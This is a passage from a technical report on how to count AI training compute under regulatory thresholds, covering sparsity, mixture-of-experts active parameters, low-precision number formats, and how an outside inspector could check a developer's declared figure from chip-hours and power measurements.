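The speedups are less convincing. Individual 2:4 multiplications ran 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast as dense ones, not twice as fast. Madhyastha and colleagues used such timings to estimate a speedup of 1.35 for the smaller model's whole run and 1.39 for the larger one's. The second figure can't be right if the dense baseline also took 48,000 steps, because the run's 38,000 dense steps would limit the speedup to 1.26 even if its sparse steps took no time. *ELAS* (2026) reports that earlier work achieved speedups of up to 1.2 on GPT-2 models.

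Evidence from running finished models also makes wide adoption look unlikely. *SpenseGPT* (2026) reports that sparse multiplications on a B200 chip range from slower than dense ones to twice as fast, depending on batch size. Qin compared adding 2:4 sparsity with moving to the next shorter number format, and found the shorter format faster and more accurate wherever the chip offered one. The longer format's extra bits reduce rounding error, but they can't restore a weight that the software has dropped. In 2026 the developers of vLLM, a popular program for running language models, removed support for 2:4 sparsity because few people used it. Developers who want faster training will probably turn to 4-bit formats first.

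### Counting active parameters

A mixture of experts replaces each feed-forward layer with many smaller blocks called experts. A small matrix, the router, scores the experts for each token, and the token passes only through those with the highest scores. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) describes Mixtral, an early open model that used two of eight experts per layer. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a much sparser model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which uses six of 384, plus one that every token shares.

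An expert that a token skips takes part in neither the forward nor the backward pass for that token. The $N$ in $6ND$ is therefore the number of active parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens:

$$6 \times 49 \times 10^9 \times 33 \times 10^{12} = 9.7 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP (active)}$$

$$6 \times 1.6 \times 10^{12} \times 33 \times 10^{12} = 3.2 \times 10^{26} \text{ FLOP (total)}$$

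The active count is just below the European threshold of $10^{25}$, and the total count is above California's. The active count is the right one, but it leaves out attention and all training after pretraining. Together these probably add at least the 3 percent needed to bring the model over the European threshold.

Developers also define active parameters differently. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that a model with 31.75 billion parameters has 3.31 billion active without the input embeddings and 3.75 billion with them, a difference of 13 percent. The lower figure is better for counting operations, since the input embeddings add none.

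*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports 8 billion active parameters for reading a prompt and 16 billion for writing an answer, because most prompt tokens can skip the second half of the network. In training, the model predicts the next token at every position, so every token goes through both halves and the 16 billion figure applies. With 45 trillion tokens, the count is $4.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, and using the lower figure would halve it. The model also has 196 billion parameters in lookup tables, in addition to the 552 billion in the network, but the tables add almost nothing to the operation count.

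### Lower loss from the same operations

The parameters that one token skips are still useful, because other tokens use them. A mixture of experts can therefore store more than a dense model that performs the same number of operations per token.

Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, measured this advantage at Amazon on models with up to 79 billion parameters, of which up to 2.7 billion were active. They fitted the following formula:

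$$L = a\,M^{-\alpha} + b\,D^{-\beta} + c\,A^{-\lambda} + j\,A^{-\delta} M^{-\gamma} G^{-\eta} + e$$

$M$ is the total number of parameters, $A$ is the share of them active for each token, and $G$ measures how finely the experts are divided. The third and fourth terms grow as $A$ shrinks, so sparsity raises the loss for a model of fixed total size. But if the number of active parameters is fixed instead, a smaller $A$ means a larger model, and the first term falls by more than the third and fourth rise.

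With their fitted constants and $G = 4$, the formula gives these losses for a model with 2 billion active parameters trained on 275 billion tokens. All three rows use $3.3 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP:

| Share of parameters skipped | Total parameters | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | 1.73 |
| 80% | 10 billion | 1.68 |
| 95% | 40 billion | 1.63 |

A model that skips only half of its parameters would need about 3.5 times as many operations to match the loss in the last row. Sarkar and colleagues found the same trend at every budget they examined, which agrees with an earlier scaling law from *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025).

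The advantage over a fully dense model is larger. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) predicts that at $10^{22}$ FLOP, a mixture of experts with 3.1 percent of the model active is more than seven times as efficient as a dense model. The figure comes from a fitted law, but that law correctly predicted highly efficient models that the researchers had left out of the fit. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) likewise finds that at $10^{20}$ FLOP, loss rises sharply as the total parameter count falls towards the active count.

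On the knowledge benchmark in *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026), Qwen's mixtures of experts also scored higher than its dense models with the same number of active parameters, though the models may differ in training as well as sparsity.

An accurate operation count therefore understates a mixture of experts relative to a dense model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also has about 3.1 percent of its parameters active. If the factor of seven applied to it, a dense model would need about $7 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to match it. A count based on active parameters would then be seven times too low, and one based on total parameters almost five times too high. This estimate is crude because the factor was predicted for another developer's models and a budget a thousand times smaller. *Towards Greater Leverage* finds that the advantage grows with compute, so the factor could be higher still. Even a factor of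 three would far outweigh the effect of 4-bit training, which makes the count about 1.3 or 1.4 times too high.

Two things limit the advantage of sparsity. Very sparse models use chips less efficiently, so they need more chip-hours for the same number of operations. Sarkar and colleagues calculate that four servers of B200 chips could not complete the $3.3 \times 10^{21}$ operations in five days if the model skipped more than 96 percent of its parameters. The best model for that hardware was less sparse, and its predicted loss was 0.031 lower than that of the sparsest one. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) found that mixtures of experts also overfit more than dense models when training data repeats, so the advantage depends on the supply of text as well.

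Sparsity is only one reason why models with equal operation counts can differ in capability. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash used less than half the operations of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, yet its base model scored 74.1 on MMLU-Pro, against 73.5 for V4-Pro's. DeepSeek attributes this partly to better training data. To allow for sparsity, a regulator could ask for the total parameter count alongside the declared compute, which is easier to justify than multiplying the compute by a disputed factor.

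### Which zeros count

Erben and colleagues recommend counting only operations that involve active or non-zero parameters. The rule works well for mixtures of experts but not for 2:4 sparsity.

An analytic count that puts only the active parameters into $6ND$ gives $3ND$ when half of the weights are zero. But, as with BitNet's one-bit weights, the savings apply to only two of the three multiplications. The third computes the gradient for the weights, and training needs it for the zeroed weights too, since otherwise they could never become nonzero again. The chip therefore performs $N + N + 2N = 4N$ operations per token rather than $3N$.

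For a hardware count, Erben and colleagues say to "substitute the according peak", presumably the sparse one. That peak includes the skipped multiplications, so the hardware count would include operations that the analytic count leaves out. In their annex, they suggest adjusting utilization instead. This works if the developer counts only the operations performed.

The rule is also unclear about zeros that the chip still multiplies. Researchers often set weights to zero in software and then run the whole matrix through ordinary circuits, which saves no time. The rule excludes multiplications by these zeros, but Erben and colleagues also advise counting the operations actually performed, which would include them.

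Evidence on learning can help settle the matter. Frantar, Evci and colleagues (2025), in *Compression Scaling Laws*, put sparsity and quantization into a single formula:

$$L = \frac{a}{(N \cdot \text{eff})^{b}} + \frac{c}{D^{d}} + e$$

The multiplier $\text{eff}$ is the effective share of the parameters. It is 0.871 with half of the weights at zero, close to the 0.857 they found for 8-bit weights and activations. With three quarters of the weights at zero it is 0.622, against 0.747 for 4-bit training. Because the number of tokens is unchanged, the multiplier also shows what share of $6ND$ the count should be:

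| Weights at zero | All positions | Non-zero operations | $6ND$ with non-zero $N$ | Effective share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| 75% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.62 |

When half of the weights are zero, counting every position is the most accurate method, but the multipliers come from a looser pattern than 2:4. In a 100-million-parameter model, Frantar and colleagues measured a loss of 3.274 with 2:4 sparsity and 3.223 with the looser pattern. By the standard loss formula, that difference lowers the effective share to roughly 0.73. Counting every position would then give a figure 1.4 times too high, and counting non-zero operations would give one only slightly too low.

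These multipliers are rough. *Unified Scaling Laws for Compressed Representations* (2025) notes that researchers have to fit a separate one for each kind of compression. The multiplier for 8-bit training is also well below the 0.99 that Kim and colleagues later found with better scaling.

Counting every position in each matrix that a token passes through is still the safer rule, because developers could easily exploit a rule that leaves out zeros. A developer planning a run of $1.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP could set half of the weights to zero in software and declare $9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. Frantar and colleagues' multiplier implies that the model would learn as much as a dense model trained with $1.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. The developer could also finish with dense steps, as Madhyastha and colleagues did, and lose almost nothing. Counting every position also removes the need to establish which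 multiplications the chip skipped.

### Routers and padding

Under that rule the router counts too, since every token passes through it. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 58 layers have a router that scores 384 experts from a list of 7,168 numbers. Together these routers have about 160 million parameters, or 0.3 percent of the model's active parameters.

When the loss spikes, DeepSeek's software temporarily uses slightly older parameters to choose experts, which takes an extra forward pass. The chips then perform about eight operations per active parameter for each token instead of six, although each step takes only about 20 percent longer. The extra pass counts under Erben and colleagues' criteria because it helps determine how the parameters change. DeepSeek uses this mode only briefly, so it adds little to the total.

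Padding should not count toward training compute, because the model learns nothing from it. Software fills short sequences with dummy tokens, and some programs also reserve a fixed number of places for each expert and fill the empty ones with zeros. The chip processes both kinds of padding. Dummy tokens made up at most one token in 10,000 in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's training sequences. Empty places can add far more. If every expert has room for 25 percent more tokens than it receives, the chip performs 25 percent more operations in those layers. Tools that count operations from matrix shapes, such as PyTorch's, include this padding, so a developer who uses one has to subtract it.

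## The same model trained three ways: how far each count misses

Suppose a developer trains the dense model from the earlier examples, with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, three times, once in BF16, once in MXFP8, and once in NVFP4 with 15 percent of the layers left in BF16. All three runs use the same data, model design and GB200 chips. The BF16 run reaches 40 percent of the chips' BF16 peak, and the whole run goes 1.8 times as fast in MXFP8 and 2.5 times as fast in NVFP4. A cluster of 2,000 chips would then finish the BF16 run in five weeks, the MXFP8 run in just under three weeks, and the NVFP4 run in two weeks.

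| Count (in $10^{24}$ FLOP unless stated) | BF16 | MXFP8 | NVFP4 | Error for NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytic count | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 1.45 times too high |
| Chip-hours, in millions | 1.67 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 1.7 times too low |
| Hardware count, BF16 peak at 40% | 6.0 | 3.3 | 2.4 | 1.7 times too low |
| Hardware count, format's own peak at 40% | 6.0 | 6.7 | 9.6 | 2.3 times too high |
| Weighted by bits | 6.0 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.9 times too low |
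| BF16-equivalent compute | 6.0 | 5.5 | 4.1 | – |

The analytic count is $6ND$, without attention. For the two hardware counts, an inspector applies the BF16 run's 40 percent utilization to all three runs. If she doesn't know the format, she uses the BF16 peak, and her count is the chip-hours times a constant. If she knows the format, she uses its peak and overcounts the MXFP8 and NVFP4 runs, because shorter formats reach a smaller share of their peak. The true utilization is 36 percent for MXFP8 and 25 percent for NVFP4, and with these figures the hardware count is $6 \times 10^{24}$ for all three runs. The bit-weighted count gives full weight to 15 percent of the NVFP4 run and quarter weight to the rest.

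The last row is an estimate that assumes the NVFP4 run ends with a loss 0.6 percent above BF16. Agrusa and colleagues found a gap of just under 1.2 percent for a dense model with 8 billion parameters, and Nvidia found about 0.3 percent for Nemotron 3 Ultra, whose operation count is close to this one. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, an 8-billion-parameter model needed 36 percent more tokens to close a gap of one percentage point. By the loss formula, the model here has less than half as much removable loss left, so closing the same gap takes about two 36 percent increases instead of one, or $1.36^2 \approx 1.85$ times the compute. Closing a gap of 0.6 percent then takes $1.85^{0.6} \approx 1.45$ times the compute. For MXFP8, the persistent errors that Kim and colleagues fitted amount to a gap of 0.13 percent, or a factor of 1.08.

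The analytic count is clearly the most accurate of these for the 8-bit run, where it is off by only 8 percent. It is also the most accurate for the 4-bit run, but by a small margin.

### Changing the assumptions

These speedups are high estimates. The 1.8 for MXFP8 comes from Nvidia's timings of single matrix multiplications, and Kim and colleagues repeated their analysis with 1.6 and 1.4 because whole runs can gain less. For NVFP4, if the model has 80 layers, a width of 10,240 and a context of 8,192 tokens, and attention and the output matrix also stay in BF16, about 79 percent of the multiplication work runs in four bits. The multiplications can then run at most 2.4 times as fast on a GB200, so a speedup of 2.5 for the whole run is slightly too high for that chip, though possible on a GB300. If multiplications took only 60 percent of the time in each BF16 step, the whole run would be about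 1.5 times as fast on the GB200.

The analytic count, the count weighted by bits and BF16-equivalent compute don't depend on speed, but the mistaken hardware counts do. If the run is $S$ times as fast and the format's peak is $r$ times the BF16 peak, they are

$$C_{\text{BF16 peak}} = \frac{6 \times 10^{24}}{S}, \qquad C_{\text{own peak}} = 6 \times 10^{24} \cdot \frac{r}{S}$$

With a speedup of 1.5, the count from the BF16 peak rises to $4.0 \times 10^{24}$, which almost exactly equals the BF16-equivalent compute, but only because the speedup happens to match the harm done by rounding. The count from the NVFP4 peak rises to $1.6 \times 10^{25}$, and this overcount grows with newer chips. At a speedup of 2.5, the NVFP4 count is $1.4 \times 10^{25}$ on a GB300 and $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ on a Rubin, so the inspector would put a model trained with $6 \times 10^{24}$ operations well over the European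 threshold.

Nvidia's 4-bit run is an extreme case. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* explains that Nvidia's earlier NVFP4 work simulated the format by rounding numbers to four bits and then multiplying them in BF16. The 12-billion-parameter model therefore had the losses of a 4-bit run but not the speed. Its analytic count is $7.2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. An inspector who applied the BF16 utilization to a GB200's NVFP4 peak would get $2.9 \times 10^{24}$, and the run would seem to break the draft treaty's limit of $10^{24}$.

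The estimate of BF16-equivalent compute is the least certain entry, and it varies far more than the others:

| Assumption about the NVFP4 run | Factor by which operations exceed BF16-equivalent compute | BF16-equivalent compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss gap of 0.3%, as in Nemotron 3 Ultra | 1.2 | $5.0 \times 10^{24}$ |
| Loss gap of 0.6% | 1.45 | $4.1 \times 10^{24}$ |
| Loss gap of 1.2%, as in the dense 8B model | 2.1 | $2.9 \times 10^{24}$ |
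| Kim and colleagues' law, extrapolated | 5.4 | $1.1 \times 10^{24}$ |

The last row differs mainly because of its BF16 loss curve, rather than its treatment of 4-bit training. With 15 percent of the layers in higher precision, Kim and colleagues' law predicts a gap of about 0.75 percent for this run, not far from the 0.6 percent assumed above. But it also predicts that a BF16 model of this size would have only 0.04 of removable loss left, compared with 0.17 under Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants. When so little removable loss remains, closing even a small gap takes a great deal of compute. The 0.04 is extrapolated from models with fewer than a billion parameters, so the last row deserves little weight as a central estimate. It does show that the answer depends as much on the shape of the BF16 curve as on the format.

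Research on other kinds of damage shows the same sensitivity. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) fits a curve of loss against compute to six runs without repeated data, then uses it to estimate how much compute a run without repetition would need to reach the same loss as each run with repetition. Loss increases of 2 to 4 percent correspond to large differences in compute, and the size of the difference depends on where the run falls on the curve.

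### The same chips for the same five weeks

Developers who use a faster format are more likely to keep the cluster for as long as planned and train a better model than to train the same model and finish early. In five weeks, the 2,000 chips could perform 2.5 times as many operations in NVFP4 as in BF16, enough to train a 158-billion-parameter model on 15.8 trillion tokens. The table assumes that rounding does the same harm in these somewhat larger runs.

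| Count (in $10^{24}$ FLOP unless stated) | BF16 | MXFP8 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours, in millions | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Analytic count | 6.0 | 10.8 | 15.0 |
| Hardware count, BF16 peak at 40% | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Hardware count, format's own peak at 40% | 6.0 | 12.0 | 24.0 |
| Weighted by bits | 6.0 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| BF16-equivalent compute | 6.0 | 10.0 | 10.4 |

Switching to NVFP4 makes the run worth about 1.7 times as much BF16 compute. Chip-hours don't change, so a limit on chip-hours would not account for the improvement. Weighting by bits is worse, because the total falls by 10 percent while the model gets better. The analytic count correctly rises, but by too much.

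The MXFP8 and NVFP4 models are almost equally good. Going from 8 bits to 4 adds 39 percent to the operation count, but the extra rounding error offsets nearly all of the benefit. Two developers with identical clusters and equally good models would declare $1.08 \times 10^{25}$ and $1.5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. Both counts are over the European threshold, so the difference has no legal effect here, but with clusters three quarters the size, only the 4-bit developer's count would be over it.

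This result depends heavily on the loss gap. If the gap were 0.3 percent, the NVFP4 run would be worth 2.1 times the BF16 run, and 4-bit training would clearly be the better choice. If the gap were 1.2 percent, the NVFP4 run would be worth only 1.2 times the BF16 run, and a developer would do better to stay with 8 bits.

### From counts to benchmark scores

Several researchers have fitted benchmark results to training compute, and their slopes show how much a counting error matters to someone predicting capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. They gave each model a capability $C_m$ and each benchmark a difficulty, and adjusted these numbers until an S-shaped curve reproduced 1,324 published scores as closely as possible. GPT-4 comes out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Capability rises with the logarithm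 of training compute $F$:

$$C_m = k \ln F + b$$

The estimates of $k$ within three generations of Meta's Llama models, where the training recipe stays the same, average 0.168. A tenfold increase in compute therefore adds 0.39 units, a little over a third of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, so the errors can be expressed in months.

Someone who knew the three-way test only through one of the counts would expect the NVFP4 model to differ from the BF16 model as follows:

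| Count used for the prediction | Expected difference, capability units | In months of progress at the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Analytic count | 0 | 0 |
| Chip-hours, or BF16 peak at 40% | −0.15 | 3.4 behind |
| Format's own peak at 40% | +0.08 | 1.7 ahead |
| Weighted by bits | −0.17 | 3.7 behind |
| BF16-equivalent compute | −0.06 | 1.4 behind |

No count is off by much more than three months. The slope is uncertain, since it ranges from 0.12 to 0.20 across the three Llama generations, but changing it within that range would not change the order of the counts.

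*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) calculates $6ND$ for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It then fits scores on MMLU-Pro, the multiple-choice test mentioned earlier, to compute, release period and developer. The paper adds fine-tuning tokens where developers published them, and relies on outside estimates of parameters and tokens for some large proprietary models. The formula has no term for number format, so any harm from 8-bit training is counted as an effect of the developer or the model. The formula as stated also doesn't distinguish active from total parameters, and the choice between them changes the count for DeepSeek-V3 18-fold.

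Ten times the compute raises the log-odds of a correct answer (the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) by 0.79. A factor of 1.45 in compute therefore changes the score of a model near 50% by about three percentage points. Among the larger models of major developers, the slope is only 0.47 and the change is about two points. Scores vary by about as much between repeated training runs, so a single comparison could easily fail to show the effect.

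The variation that compute doesn't explain is far larger. Among models from the same developer, after allowing for compute and release period, those at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. If this efficiency follows a bell curve on a log scale, a typical prediction from compute is off by a factor of 4.3. An independent counting error, typically a factor of 1.45, would raise this to 4.5. An error of 2.3, such as from assuming the wrong utilization, would raise it to 5.3, and an error of 10, like the gap between the two counts for the Commission's Model H, would raise it to 15. Correcting for precision would therefore hardly improve predictions, but avoiding gross errors in the hardware count would help.

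Operation counts predict performance better among the most capable models. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of the best models' performance to their compute, mainly because compute grew by a factor of nearly 5,000 between the top models of their first and last periods. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) also finds that benchmark accuracy follows training compute predictably. None of these studies compares models that differ only in format, so they can show how much a counting error matters but not which count is right.

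### Thresholds and better algorithms

The European and Californian thresholds, $10^{25}$ and $10^{26}$, are a factor of ten apart. An error by a factor of 1.45 covers 16 percent of that distance on a log scale. If 4-bit models were spread evenly between the thresholds on that scale, about one in six of those declared there would have BF16-equivalent compute below $10^{25}$. Weighting by bits undercounts instead, and would put more than a quarter of the 4-bit models whose BF16-equivalent compute lies between the thresholds below the lower one. These errors combine when people use different counts. For the NVFP4 run in the first table, the highest total is 4.4 times the lowest, a gap of nearly two thirds of the distance between the thresholds.

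Better algorithms and data have a larger effect, because they reduce the compute needed for a given capability every year. Estimates of the speed vary widely:

- *The Price of Progress* (2025) infers a factor of about 3 a year from the falling price of running models, after removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware.
- *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of 2 to 6.
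- Ho and colleagues arrive at 6, with results from 1 to 50 depending on which Llama generation supplies the slope.
- In February 2026 Anson Ho gave a best guess of 10 in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tracks the cheapest model to reach each level of capability and arrives at the figure in its title.

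Mertens and colleagues' estimate of progress shared by all developers, 7.5 times between early 2023 and late 2024, works out at roughly 3.5 a year. The next table gives the number of months in which each rate of progress would make up for a counting error:

| Error | 3 times a year | 6 times | 10 times | 60 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.45 (analytic count, NVFP4) | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 1.9 (weighted by bits) | 7.1 | 4.3 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
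| 2.3 (own peak at 40%) | 9.1 | 5.6 | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| 10 (distance between the thresholds) | 25 | 15 | 12 | 6.7 |

By Ho's best guess, a model just under the European threshold at the end of a year is as capable as one just under the Californian threshold was at the start. *The Closing Window* (2026) puts the range of estimates at 3 to 60 and concludes that thresholds have to fall as efficiency rises. The choice of counting rule for 4-bit training matters much less, because leaving the threshold unchanged for a year would lose more accuracy than the best precision weight could restore.

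The rates may not hold for every run. Developers differ in how good their data is, and Ho suggests that much of the gain may come from better data, though he is not sure the numbers add up. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the gain also depends on scale. An earlier study estimated a 22,000-fold improvement over ten years, but for runs of $10^{16}$ FLOP the gain could be as little as 20-fold. Most of the gain came from two changes that help more in larger runs: the move to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between parameters and data.

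Counting errors still matter if they put models in the wrong order, because Erben and colleagues recommend using thresholds to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models rather than to track a fixed level of capability. Progress that reaches all developers at about the same time lowers the compute everyone needs, so it leaves the order of this year's models largely intact. An error that affects only 4-bit models can change that order, though it should be weighed against the 41-fold spread in efficiency between models from the same developer.

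### Where the order of the counts reverses

The analytic count is more accurate than the bit-weighted count in the three-way test, but by a fairly narrow margin. The bit-weighted count becomes more accurate once the number of operations is more than about 1.66 times the BF16-equivalent compute, which at this scale corresponds to a loss gap of 0.8 percent. The large runs described earlier have gaps both above and below that figure, so equal counting may not be the better rule for every large 4-bit run today.

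A persistent error would make the reversal certain at a large enough budget. Under Kim and colleagues' law, with 15 percent of the layers in higher precision, weighting by bits becomes more accurate than the analytic count at about $10^{22}$ FLOP. At $10^{26}$ FLOP, the analytic count would be 16 times too high and the count weighted by bits six times too high. The law would also change the result of the fixed-cluster test. Five weeks in NVFP4 would be equivalent to only $2.0 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP of BF16 compute, a third of what the same chips achieve in BF16, while MXFP8 would be equivalent to $7.9 \times 10^{24}$. But Nemotron 3 Ultra's gap was less than half what the law predicts, so the reversal probably happens at a much larger budget than the law implies, if it happens at all.

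Below four bits, the count weighted by bits would probably become the more accurate of the two at any budget. By Kumar and colleagues' formula, a 2-bit version of the test model would have about 7 percent as many effective parameters as the 16-bit version. A 16-bit model of that smaller size could match it with about $4 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP of training. The analytic count would still be $6 \times 10^{24}$, or 15 times too high, while weighting by bits would give $7.5 \times 10^{23}$, less than twice too high. The formula is too pessimistic about current 4-bit training by a factor of about 2.5. If it were off by the same factor at two bits, the analytic count would be six times too high and the count weighted by bits about 1.4 times too low.

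## Checking a declared figure from outside

The comparisons so far assume that someone knows the model's parameter count, the number of training tokens and the number format. An inspector from a rival state would probably know much less, because the developer would keep its code private. She might count the chips in a data centre, establish how long they ran and measure the power they drew. She would then have to judge whether the declared compute is plausible and whether the chips had time left for an undeclared run.

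### Compute accounting

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, call this comparison compute accounting. The inspector estimates the data centre's total computing, then works out how much of it the declared jobs explain. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes the same goal, which is that the unexplained chip-hours must be too few for a violation.

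The simplest of the three methods that Baker and colleagues describe compares hours. The inspector measures how long the chips were active, for example with an electricity meter on each server's supply, and compares the result with

$$\text{chip-hours accounted for} = \frac{\text{declared operations}}{\text{peak operations per hour} \times \text{MFU}}$$

She has to check the declared operations separately, from the model's design or by re-running parts of the program.

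The BF16 run in the three-way test used $6 \times 10^{24}$ operations and 1.67 million chip-hours on GB200 chips, at 40 percent of their 16-bit peak. An inspector who doesn't know the utilization, or doesn't know the format either, could reach very different results:

| Peak assumed | MFU assumed | Chip-hours accounted for | Share of actual hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 20% | 3.33 million | 200% |
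| BF16 | 40% | 1.67 million | 100% |
| BF16 | 60% | 1.11 million | 67% |
| NVFP4 | 60% | 0.28 million | 17% |

To be conservative, an outside verifier should assume a high model FLOP utilization (MFU) and a high peak throughput for the chips. If the true MFU is 40 percent and she assumes 20 percent, the declared run seems to need twice as many hours as the chips ran, so a developer could declare only half the work and still account for every hour. Assuming 60 percent removes that gap, but then a third of an honest developer's hours look unexplained. Baker and colleagues suggest using the best MFU that developers achieve in practice on similar work, rather than an extreme figure, and helping the developer reach it if necessary.

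The chip's stated peak needs the same caution. A chip maker from the developer's own country might understate it, so Baker and colleagues propose comparing the chip with known ones or scanning its circuits. For the declared run, the inspector should use the peak for the run's number format, once someone has verified that format. The declaration doesn't show which format any undeclared work used, so the inspector should use the chip's highest peak for any unexplained hours.

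Another method compares operations instead of hours. The inspector estimates from power and other measurements how many operations the chips carried out, and compares that total with

$$\text{hardware operations accounted for} = \text{declared operations} \times \frac{\text{HFU}}{\text{MFU}}$$

The ratio allows for recomputation. The conservative choices here are a high estimate of the total and a low ratio, and a ratio of 1 is the most cautious. Full recomputation makes the ratio 4/3. If the inspector allows 4/3 and the developer recomputed nothing, a quarter of the measured operations could belong to another job. Allowing only 1 would make a quarter of the operations in an honest run look suspicious if the developer recomputed everything. An agreement could settle this by capping the ratio, though a ban on recomputation would make training considerably less efficient.

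The most cautious assumptions of these two methods contradict each other for training, presumably because a developer may need some recomputation to reach the best possible MFU. An inspector who uses both can't take the strictest value for every assumption.

The remaining method matches physical signatures, such as power draw over time, and doesn't require an MFU. The inspector runs the declared job on similar chips in a secure facility, or models it, to find the pattern it should produce. She then counts only the chip-hours that fit that pattern.

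Recent tests of signatures are encouraging. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) used simulated power readings for a whole facility. When the operator made no attempt to hide the training, the method detected at least 96 percent of runs with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, using only two readings a second. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used 23.4 hours of recordings of the current that a chip drew while idle, training a model or running one. A detector fitted only to permitted work flagged at least 99.9 percent of the time windows with prohibited training, but it depends on a complete and honest recording of the permitted work. Both methods detect training without counting its operations, so they can support a declared total but can't produce one.

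### How wide the range is

Suppose the inspector knows only that the GB200 chips ran for 1.67 million hours. If she assumes an MFU between 20 and 60 percent and any of the chip's three main training formats, the possible totals differ by a factor of 12:

| Known besides chip-hours | Possible operations (FLOP) | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $3.0 \times 10^{24}$ to $3.6 \times 10^{25}$ | 12 |
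| MFU is 40% of the format's peak | $6.0 \times 10^{24}$ to $2.4 \times 10^{25}$ | 4 |
| Format is BF16 | $3.0 \times 10^{24}$ to $9.0 \times 10^{24}$ | 3 |
| Format is NVFP4 | $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ to $3.6 \times 10^{25}$ | 3 |
| Format is BF16 and MFU is 40% | $6.0 \times 10^{24}$ | 1 |

The factor of 12 is the product of 4 from the format and 3 from utilization. Learning the format therefore narrows the range more than learning the MFU does, and for BF16 it also puts the whole range below the European threshold. On an H100, utilization is the more useful fact:

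| Chip | Factor from format | Factor from utilization | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| GB200 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| GB300 | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| Rubin | 8.75 | 3 | 26 |

These figures somewhat overstate the format's effect, because 4-bit runs keep some work in 16 bits. For the dense model in the three-way test, the multiplications could run at most 2.4 times as fast as in BF16 on a GB200. If no 16-bit run exceeds 60 percent of its peak, the 4-bit run could not exceed about 36 percent of the NVFP4 peak, and the top of the range would fall to $2.2 \times 10^{25}$. Utilization would then contribute slightly more to the width of the range than the format does. But an inspector who needs an upper limit shouldn't rely on this correction, because better training recipes may move more of the work to 4 bits.

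On recent chips, the numerical format is the first thing to ask for, because it is easier to state than an average over weeks of training, and a utilization percentage means little without it. Declaring the average speed of each chip, here $10^{15}$ FLOP/s, would remove the whole range, but developers usually calculate that speed from the analytic count, so it would only restate the declared figure.

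Outside estimators have usually had to guess. Epoch AI gives typical utilization for large runs as 30 to 50 percent. For OpenAI's ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, it assumed FP16 because the announcement gave no format. The announcement did give roughly 2,500 days of V100 time, and with 30 percent utilization the estimate is

$$2{,}500 \times 86{,}400 \times 1.25 \times 10^{14} \times 0.3 = 8.1 \times 10^{21}$$

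FP16 was a sensible guess for a V100, which has no faster floating-point format. On a GB200, assuming 16-bit arithmetic and 30 to 50 percent utilization gives $4.5 \times 10^{24}$ to $7.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP for the hours above. That range would be far too low if the run used 4-bit arithmetic, and a verifier needs to avoid underestimates.

Number format also affects how many of a data centre's chip-hours the inspector has to account for. A GB200 at 60 percent of its BF16 peak would need 185,000 chip-hours to perform $10^{24}$ operations, the limit in the draft treaty discussed earlier. At 60 percent of its NVFP4 peak, it would need 46,000. To rule out such a run at this data centre, the inspector would have to account for 89 percent of the chip-hours if only 16-bit training were possible, and 97 percent if 4-bit training were possible too.

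Counting chip-hours alone will rarely account for 97 percent of them. With the cautious MFU of 60 percent, a third of the hours in the honestly declared BF16 run were unexplained, enough for $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ operations in NVFP4, or twelve times the limit. Baker and colleagues recommend combining chip-hours with physical signatures to reduce this kind of uncertainty. The combination looks necessary for a limit as low as $10^{24}$ in a data centre of this size.

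### Estimating operations from power

Every operation uses energy, so an electricity meter offers another route to a total. Baker and colleagues propose multiplying the power draw at each moment by the chip's efficiency and adding up the results:

$$\text{total operations} = \int P(t)\,\eta(t)\,dt$$

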